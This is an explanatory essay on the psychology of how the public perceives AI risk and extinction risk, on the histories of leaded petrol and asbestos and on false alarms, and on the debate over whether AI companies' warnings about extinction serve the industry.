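A technology can have large risks and large benefits at once, as chemotherapy does. Yet people who consider a technology very useful tend to consider it safe, and people who consider it dangerous tend to see little use in it. *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and co-authors, 2000) argued that people base both judgements on a general good or bad feeling about the technology.

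To test whether people judge risks and benefits by how much they like something, a shortcut called the affect heuristic, researchers gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People's judgements of whichever they weren't told about tended to change too, in the opposite direction. Suppose a reader rates the benefits of nuclear power at 4 out of 10 and its risks at 7. She then reads a page about how much electricity it supplies and raises her benefit rating to 7. The page doesn't mention accidents or waste, so her risk rating should stay at 7. But if she relies on the affect heuristic, she now likes nuclear power more and might lower her risk rating to 5.

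She might also have reasoned that a country would take particular care of such a valuable source of electricity. But feeling is the more likely explanation, because reasoning takes time, and Finucane and her colleagues found in another experiment that people linked low risk with high benefit more strongly when they had to answer quickly.

The heuristic leads people who hear mostly about a technology's benefits to underrate its risks, and vice versa. Its effect on opinion about AI therefore depends on what people have been reading.

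In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) divided 2,142 Americans into groups. Some read a short text about how AI could save energy, others read one about how much electricity it uses, and a control group read neither. All then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group's average was 8.5. The favourable text raised the rating by 20.5 points, and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29.4. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

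If one general feeling lay behind every judgement, the texts should also have changed opinions about things they did not mention. The unfavourable text did so, lowering expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. The favourable text raised them by only 1.8 points, which could easily be chance, although it did make people more willing to pay for an AI chatbot. Bad news about AI may affect a wider range of opinions than good news. Brodeur and colleagues point out a simpler explanation, that the favourable text dealt mainly with heating and cooling buildings, while the unfavourable one dealt with AI more broadly.

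They also asked about policy. Their abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of favourable messages about AI, but the evidence for this is weak. Support fell by 4.2 points on a 200-point scale, which was not significant at the usual threshold even in a one-sided test (p = 0.069). The unfavourable text raised support for regulation by 5.4 points, which was significant. The favourable text had a much larger effect on support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling, which rose by 15.4 points.

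### Optimism bias and extinction

Optimism bias is a tendency to expect a better future than the evidence warrants. In a well-known experiment, Neil Weinstein (1980) asked students to compare their own chances of various events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones, although the average student's chances must equal the class average.

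Part of this result may come from the method, as Harris and Hahn argued in 2011. If 5 students in a class of 100 will get a certain disease, the average risk is 5 per cent, and the 95 who will never get it would be right to call their own risk below average. The class would then look optimistic even if every student predicted correctly.

With everyday harms, this bias would lead people to think that AI will take other people's jobs rather than their own. It works differently for extinction, which would affect everyone. People could still underestimate the overall risk, but recent surveys show little sign of it. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, was 5 per cent in the United States, 15 per cent in China, and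 6 per cent in a separate survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk. The answers depend on how the question is asked, though. When an older study asked people when humanity would die out, only 3.1 per cent gave a time within the next hundred years.

People might accept that extinction is possible and still give it little weight if they thought it only slightly worse than other disasters. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using a thought experiment from Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the second and third means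 regarding extinction as uniquely bad, since humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe.

They put the question in five versions, each to a different group, first in Britain and then in the United States.

| Version of the question | Britons who judged extinction uniquely bad | Americans who did |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children, but nobody dies | 47% | 29% |
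| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors go on to a long and almost perfect future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people judging extinction focus on the immediate victims and overlook the future that would be lost. The scenarios about zebras and a childless population were meant to make people think less about human deaths, and more people then noticed that a species would end. But in the American sample, the result for the childlessness scenario was not quite statistically significant. Among Oxford students, 37 per cent judged extinction uniquely bad without a prompt, compared with 77 per cent after reading about a perfect future.

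Someone who counts only deaths would be right to choose the first difference. With 8 billion people alive, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. Philosophers disagree about whether people who will never be born also count, so the unprompted answer could reflect a moral view instead of an oversight. The reminder is the best test of this because it told people nothing they could not have thought of themselves. It still roughly doubled the share who judged extinction uniquely bad, so many people had probably overlooked the future. The version with the perfect future is less informative because it added a new fact to the reminder.

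In another experiment by Schubert and colleagues, 78 per cent of American participants called human extinction bad, and on average they favoured spending on prevention over areas such as education and health care. Coleman and colleagues found that 63 per cent of Americans surveyed agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another group ranked eight issues, reducing this risk came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

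Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities in two ways. In one experiment, they asked participants how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Some participants first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million. This group's median answer for extinction was 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the others. Yet when both groups weighed extinction against current problems such as homelessness, their answers were almost the same. In the other experiment, participants took a lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on multiplying the probability of a disaster by its size, but this didn't change their priorities either.

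Both attempts failed, which suggests that people have other reasons for ranking extinction low besides not having done the arithmetic. The failures also suggest a limit to the results of Schubert and colleagues: a reminder can change how bad people say extinction would be, but it may not change what they want governments to do.

### Suspicion of new technology

In some experiments, people judged new technologies more harshly than old ones. Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, used aerogel, an extremely light solid that few people have heard of. They told some participants that it was invented 15 years before they were born, and others that it was invented 15 years after. Participants rated aerogel's impact on society more favourably when they believed it was older than they were.

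Smiley and Fisher called this status quo thinking, in which people treat whatever existed when they were born as part of how the world works and see anything later as a disruption. Fisher says in Nautilus' *Why Are People Biased Against New Technology?* (2022) that in further studies they asked about more than 60 real technologies, and that people were more sceptical of a technology the older they had been when it appeared.

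The aerogel result is less secure than the rest. Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, repeated the experiment with 396 people. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 1.15 when aerogel was supposedly older than the participant and 1.04 when it was newer, a difference that could easily be chance. Wu's replication is not peer reviewed, and it doesn't rule out the original effect, because about three in ten studies of that size would miss an effect as large as the one Smiley and Fisher reported. Both groups rated aerogel favourably on average, so the bias, if real, made people slightly less enthusiastic about it rather than alarmed.

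Trusting older technology is partly sensible. If people have used something widely for fifty years, most of its harms have had time to appear. Fisher makes a similar point about the "filter of time". But the preference for old things extends to cases where safety hardly matters. *Longer is Better?*, from the University of Arkansas, reports experiments in which people found a painting more pleasing, and a live oak more beautiful, the older they believed it to be. *Recency negativity* (Inbar, Phelps and Rozin, 2020) reports that people also rate newer food crops less favourably, including those bred by conventional methods.

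These findings seem to contradict those of Clark and colleagues, whose students were most hopeful about the technology they knew least about, but the questions were different. Clark and colleagues measured whether people expected a technology to succeed at its task, while Smiley and Fisher asked about its impact on society. A person could be confident that swarms of robots will dig up more thorium and still dislike what the robots would do to miners.

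People may also be quick to see intentions in machines. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review the theory that evolution left humans too ready to detect other minds, because missing a predator is more dangerous than mistaking a moving bush for one (*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*). This tendency might lead someone to suspect a chatbot of malice, which would add to alarm. But Freire and colleagues also describe people who treat chatbots as friends or trusted experts, so seeing a mind in a machine could either increase or reduce fear of it.

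### Negative headlines

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed records from Upworthy, a website that had shown randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, or about 23 extra clicks for a headline that would otherwise have drawn 1,000. An editor who always kept the version with the most clicks would gradually publish gloomier headlines, even without intending to.

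Robertson and her co-authors found, however, that expressions of sadness attracted clicks, while expressions of fear slightly reduced them. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that websites gain readers by frightening them about AI. Upworthy was also an unusual site, known for uplifting stories, and its visitors may have wanted different things than readers of a daily newspaper do.

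### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the Distraction Argument in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits.

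The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms. In every case, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about extinction means worrying less about discrimination. The experiments were large, and Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose their analysis after seeing the results.

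But critics who make the Distraction Argument are often concerned with newspapers and parliaments, where time and space are limited. A survey participant can tick "very concerned" for both extinction and discrimination, but if a parliamentary committee with one afternoon for AI spends it on extinction, it will not hear about discrimination, however much its members care. The experiments don't show whether this happens, or whether companies talk about doom for strategic reasons.

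### From the laboratory to public debate

Optimism bias would lead people to neglect harms of every kind, and so would the technology effect if they expected a later invention to fix those harms. The habit of thinking only about immediate victims would lead them to neglect extinction without reducing their concern about everyday harms. Status quo bias and the appeal of bad news would produce alarm, mostly about whatever technology is new. The affect heuristic would strengthen whichever impression people already had. One person could have all of these tendencies, and worry about smartphones while assuming that somebody will make superintelligence safe.

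The experiments can't show which tendency is strongest, because a few percentage points of an imaginary investment can't be compared with a tenth of a point on a rating of aerogel or with 23 extra clicks. A bias also doesn't show that the resulting belief is false. For example, AI may be dangerous even if people distrust it partly because it is new.

Laboratory tasks also leave out most of what happens in a public debate. Participants read a text chosen by the researcher, usually once, and answer alone. Outside the laboratory, people choose what to read, hear the same claims for years, and argue with friends and opponents, while companies and campaigners pay to promote their views. These influences can outweigh a bias that looks reliable in an experiment. Content analyses show that coverage of AI before ChatGPT was mostly favourable, but it should have been mostly negative if the appeal of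 negative words decided what newspapers print.

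## Case histories of late warnings, false alarms and interested parties

Nobody can yet say how much harm AI will do, but researchers have measured the damage from some older technologies and can compare it with what the public heard at the time. The European Environment Agency collected such histories in *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. According to the chapters on leaded petrol and asbestos, governments were slow to act on harms that some people had recognised early.

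### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, chief chemist at General Motors (GM), found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol would cure engine knock, a fault in which fuel ignites too soon. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report that a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would linger in the air of busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked GM about this, Midgley replied that the company had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

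GM, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of its name and sales literature. The government's Bureau of Mines tested the exhaust fumes on animals, but GM paid for the work, and the bureau had to submit its draft reports to Ethyl for approval. Bureau staff had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in internal letters.

In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within about a week, and 35 others had severe neurological symptoms. Newspapers ran headlines about "mad gas" above pictures of men in straitjackets, and reporters from *The New York Times* uncovered more than 300 cases of lead poisoning at another plant. New York State banned leaded petrol. The press did not neglect these deaths. But the day after the fifth man died, the Bureau of Mines published a report that found no danger to the public,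 and *The New York Times* reported that finding in a headline.

The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925 and meant to spend two or three days on alternatives, such as mixing alcohol into petrol. The conference ended in less than seven hours, and hardly anyone mentioned the alternatives. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died.

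Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, told the conference that leaded petrol was safe because 27 months of use had produced no known poisonings among the public. A week earlier he had written privately that he agreed with a scientist who wanted the public to stop using lead, but that he feared "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions".

Ethyl suspended sales while a committee studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers for seven months. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause disease and urged the Public Health Service to keep investigating, which the service never did. For the next forty years Ethyl and GM paid for and ran all the studies of the additive. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, on the grounds that it was entirely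 safe.

The industry's leading expert, Robert Kehoe, found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive and in farmers from a remote Mexican village. He concluded that such amounts were natural and therefore harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors, which meant that Kehoe's comparison groups were contaminated too. After Patterson refused research money from Ethyl, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

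Public funding for research on children resumed in the 1970s. In 1979 Needleman, who later co-wrote the agency's chapter, published a study of milk teeth that linked lead to an average loss of 5 IQ points. The industry dismissed this loss as small, and no parent could notice it in one child. But on a standard IQ scale, if every child lost 5 points, the share scoring below 70 would rise from about 2.3 to 4.8 per cent, or about 25,000 more children in every million. The share scoring above 130 would fall from 2.3 to 1.0 per cent.

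GM had sold its share of Ethyl by 1970, when it announced that its new cars would have catalytic converters, which lead ruins. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol, and the industry sued but eventually lost. The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976 and 2.0 in 2000. Needleman had fought the industry for years and was not a neutral historian, but the evidence for this fall does not depend on his account of anyone's motives. The United States ended the use of leaded petrol in cars in 1995. Algeria was the last country to do so, in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

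### Asbestos

Asbestos resists fire and insulates well. The first large mine opened in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had used asbestos in more than 100 products. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its dust was injuring workers' lungs and that the particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that officials ignored such reports without refuting them.

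A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, treated a 33-year-old man who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but nobody checked the story. Murray thought the disease had become less likely because factories now took more trouble to control dust. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked with asbestos. By 1918 American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

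The British government commissioned a proper study of asbestos workers only in the late 1920s. It found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 per cent of those who had worked with asbestos for at least twenty years. This was probably an underestimate, because the study left out people who had become too ill to work. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 but prosecuted only two offenders over the next 37 years.

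In 1953 the asbestos manufacturer Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its workers. He found that long-serving workers had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer, and he published the result in 1955 despite the directors' attempts to suppress it. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that a few months of exposure can cause. Some of their patients had been exposed only by playing on waste dumps as children.

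Mesothelioma appears about 40 years after first exposure, and lung cancer after 20 to 25 years. In every decade, people could therefore repeat Murray's reassurance that dust levels had fallen and nobody had yet fallen ill from the lower levels. By the time anyone could test the claim, factories had reduced the dust again. Visitors to the factories also got a misleading impression of workers' health, because the pensioners they met at the annual party were the healthy survivors.

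Asbestos slowed fires and improved brakes, and in 1967 *The Lancet* argued that it could save more lives than it could endanger. Gee and Greenberg say this grossly underestimated the harm. They expected asbestos to cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years, and note that substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s. A study for Greenpeace calculated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have had some 34,000 fewer victims. Greenpeace campaigns on such questions, but the choice of 1965 is fair because most experts already accepted by then that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

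| | Leaded petrol in the United States | Asbestos in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| First warning to officials | 1922 | 1898 |
| First official study of workers' health | 1925–26 | about 1930 |
| Strong evidence of wider harm | 1965–79 | 1955–64 |
| End of use | 1995 | 1999 |

Leaded petrol remained in use for 73 years after the first warning, and asbestos for 101. These figures exaggerate the delay, because a government cannot ban everything that one chemist or inspector finds worrying. Counted from the strong evidence of wider harm, the delay was 16 to 30 years for leaded petrol and 35 to 44 for asbestos. But officials were partly to blame for how late that evidence arrived. The committee of 1926 had asked for the research that could have supplied it.

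### False alarms

Governments and newspapers also worry about things that turn out to be harmless. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases in which somebody alleged that a government regulated a minor or nonexistent risk. They accepted only four as false alarms: the 1976 US swine flu scare, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize blight. They concluded that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is a poor reason to avoid precautions.

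The count of four false alarms depends on a strict definition, under which a case qualified only if a government had acted and scientists had since become highly confident that the activity was safe. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third remained unsettled. The four false alarms are one in 22 of all the cases, but roughly one in eight of those that were settled.

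Hansen and Tickner also excluded scares that led to no regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That makes sense in a study of regulators, but the vaccine scare matters in a study of public discussion because it was a false alarm that a great many people heard. Their category of real risks is also generous. It includes acid rain because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although most forests were not known to have suffered.

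According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Allan Mazur examined 31 public controversies over health risks between 1948 and 1971, which another researcher had identified in the 1970s, before the outcomes were clear. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid. Mazur's book was also one of the main sources for the list of 88 cases from which Hansen and Tickner accepted four as false alarms, so the two studies used very different standards.

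*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, describes how people had similar fears about the effects of novels, radio and smartphones on the young. In Orben's account, politicians turn to scientists for reassurance, and the scientists start again from nothing because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they can reach firm conclusions, a newer technology replaces the one they are studying. Orben's argument is mainly about wasted research. It does not show that every such fear was groundless, and a society that moves on before the evidence arrives could overlook a real harm.

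The European Environment Agency's histories cannot show how often societies neglect harms, because the agency chose them as cases of neglect. The first volume contained no false alarms. Anyone looking back from a known disaster will usually find an early warning, but could also find one for many harmless products. Mazur's list is better evidence of how often public warnings are right, but it omits every harm that never became a controversy. The agency's cases are most useful for showing how people came to ignore correct warnings.

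### Why early warnings had little effect

One explanation is that a new product quickly benefits people who know they are benefiting, such as its makers, while its harms appear later and among people who may never learn the cause. In slides about the agency's project, the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) applies the same idea to regulation, saying that the costs come soon, fall on particular parties and are often exaggerated, while the benefits come later and reach many people.

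Leaded petrol fits this pattern well. In 1973 an industry advertisement claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, about 33 times the official estimate of 30,000. Germany limited lead to 0.15 grams per litre from 1976, while Britain, which had Europe's largest factory for lead additives, decided on the same limit only in 1981. Asbestos fits less well because, although the cancers came late, asbestosis had obvious victims from the start. In the 1920s a doctor in Rochdale was seeing 10 to 12 cases a year. These victims had little power, and Turner Brothers was paying some of their widows £1 a week.

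Interested parties can also change sides. GM helped to end leaded petrol once it wanted to sell catalytic converters. In Britain, a campaign backed by a millionaire publicised the evidence on lead, and in 1983, with an election approaching, the government accepted a recommendation for lead-free petrol within half an hour of its publication.

Another explanation is that reporters depend on companies for announcements and access, which would help account for the many industry sources in British news about AI. The two histories give this explanation little support. In 1924 reporters from *The New York Times* had trouble getting facts from companies and hospitals, but found hundreds of victims anyway. Slow poisoning was harder to report, because there were no sudden deaths and no independent studies. After 1926 the danger of lead to the public received almost no public attention for about 35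 years.

Controlling the evidence seems to have mattered more than controlling reporters. In the early 1960s the American doctor Irving Selikoff had to study asbestos workers through union records because a manufacturer refused to show him its own. Once strong evidence existed, journalists could make a difference. In 1982 a British television documentary followed a 47-year-old woman dying of mesothelioma after working for a few months in an asbestos factory, and the government soon tightened its rules.

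Researchers can also favour new technology without pressure from a company. Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how innovations spread, warned of a pro-innovation bias, the assumption that people should adopt an innovation widely and soon. He found it in his own field, where organisations that promoted innovations often paid for the research and successful innovations left more to study than rejected ones.

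In his private letter, Hayhurst accepted the medical objection to lead but set it aside for the sake of progress. Ethyl was paying him, so nobody can tell how much of this was conviction. *The Lancet* had no such obvious motive for defending asbestos, but by 1967 asbestos had been in use for more than eighty years, so the journal was defending a familiar material rather than a new one.

### AI companies in 2026

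AI companies have at least as much reason to protect their products as the Ethyl Corporation had. Anthropic's planned share sale, for example, could suffer if investors linked its models to harm that might lead to lawsuits or strict laws.

When Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, CBS News pointed out that AI executives had themselves openly acknowledged the danger to humanity. The public has therefore heard warnings about the risk of extinction from the companies that make AI. The manufacturers of leaded petrol never warned the public, and Midgley denied that the petrol was dangerous.

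A company can be frank about a general danger and still say little about a particular failure. Hugging Face was the first to tell the public about the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not yet connected it with its own agents. Companies also still use the older defence. In a March 2026 trial over whether social media are addictive by design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the products.

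Political language can also make a warning less clear. President Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, which Common Dreams calls inane. Someone used to that meaning who hears that superintelligence could kill people may think of the chatbot on their phone and dismiss the warning. Pollsters could test this by asking people what they think the word means.

The common reassurance that AI has been in public use for years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that it is safe, just as 27 months without a known poisoning were weak evidence that leaded petrol was safe. But doctors had known since antiquity that lead damages the mind, and Murray had seen a patient harmed by asbestos, whereas no superintelligence yet exists that could have harmed anyone. The histories of lead and asbestos therefore give more support to warnings about harms that AI has already caused than to predictions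 of extinction. They give no reason to dismiss those predictions, and stopping after the damage became clear, which finally worked for lead, would be impossible after an extinction.

### The argument that talk of extinction helps the industry

Some critics think that AI companies exaggerate the danger of extinction because it is good for business. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI executives with the tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future threats, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and lets the executives claim that only they can control what they have built. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that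 campaigns against harmful uses of automated systems.

Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the order of events. Official documents on AI risk from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in training new language models, but none of them paused. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and praised the American companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril adds that she pushed to weaken the Act a few months later.

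The same events have other explanations. The official documents came out before ChatGPT, when AI could do much less. The call for a pause came from campaigners at the Future of Life Institute, though executives signed it. An executive might sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone, since competitors would overtake the company. Kayser-Bril admits he is guessing about motives. He thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than planned it together.

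*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) argues that talk of an AI threat serves the industry "intentionally or coincidentally", so the argument does not depend on a conspiracy. Leading AI companies often argue that nobody can be sure every developer will build a safe system, so only companies with strong internal controls should receive a licence. Such a rule would keep out smaller rivals, and outsiders could not check the controls because the leading companies work largely in secret. Grba also thinks that engineers who warn about their own products should lose credibility for building them, but that in practice the warning makes them look responsible.

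This account of who would gain from a licensing rule is plausible. Companies do seek such advantages, as Ethyl did when it used its control of the additive to restrict competitors. Grba is less convincing when he cites a racist email that Bostrom wrote as a student and the crimes of a cryptocurrency entrepreneur from effective altruism, a charitable movement that shares many views with researchers who study human extinction. These may be reasons to distrust particular people, but they have no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous or whether talking about it weakens regulation.

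For each supposed effect of talk about extinction, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They agree that technology executives are prominent in debates about AI policy. But executives have long been prominent in debates about other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. Money and position explain executives' prominence better than talk of extinction does.

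They also doubt that companies consistently steer attention to the future. In 2024 Google's chief executive called biased pictures from its Gemini model unacceptable, and the company withdrew the feature for more testing. That July the press reported a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers alleging that the company's contracts stopped employees from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to spread alarm would have little reason to stop such warnings, but it might welcome vague alarm about the future while keeping specific failures quiet, so the complaint doesn't rule out Kayser-Bril's explanation.

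Swoboda and colleagues' best evidence comes from California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, saying it could burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation. If talk of extinction mainly drew politicians away from present harms, the opposite result would have been more likely. One governor's decisions can't show whether the same is true in Brussels or Washington, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible. They conclude only that the claims of distraction made so far are largely unsupported. Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about catastrophe did not reduce readers' concern about present harms supports that conclusion.

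### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

Some critics say that companies hide the danger, and others say that companies exaggerate it. Both groups think the companies shape public discussion to suit themselves. Executives who are hiding the danger should sound more alarmed in their private messages than in public, while executives who are exaggerating it should sound calmer in private or discuss how to use the fear.

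Companies' internal files do come to light. Gee and Greenberg note that asbestos trials often exposed contradictions between what companies said and what they did. Needleman recalled a dinner at which a DuPont employee told him that the company would not spend $100 million on a safer additive, because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. On that account, the public argument about children's health had no influence on the decision. Needleman's recollection is weak evidence, because it concerns a remark made during an evening with a good deal of wine. A memo recording the same reasoning would be strong evidence.

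Lobbying records would also help show whether a company talks about extinction as a diversion. If it does, it would likely support mild rules about future systems and oppose rules about present harms. A company that takes the danger seriously would likely support strict rules about future systems, even if they delayed its own products. Researchers could also count executives' statements about extinction each month. An increase whenever a parliament debates discrimination or privacy would support Kayser-Bril's argument, while an increase after each major new model would suggest that the models caused the worry.

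If the companies' warnings are a strategy, it has become a risky one. Swoboda and colleagues predicted in January 2025 that frightening the public would probably lead to more regulation of AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence and temporarily pause work on advanced AI. Sanders justified it by quoting the industry's admissions that it did not fully understand the technology. The bill had not become law, so the warnings had not yet led to these restrictions. If it came close to passing, the companies' response would show whether they wanted politicians to act on the danger they had described.
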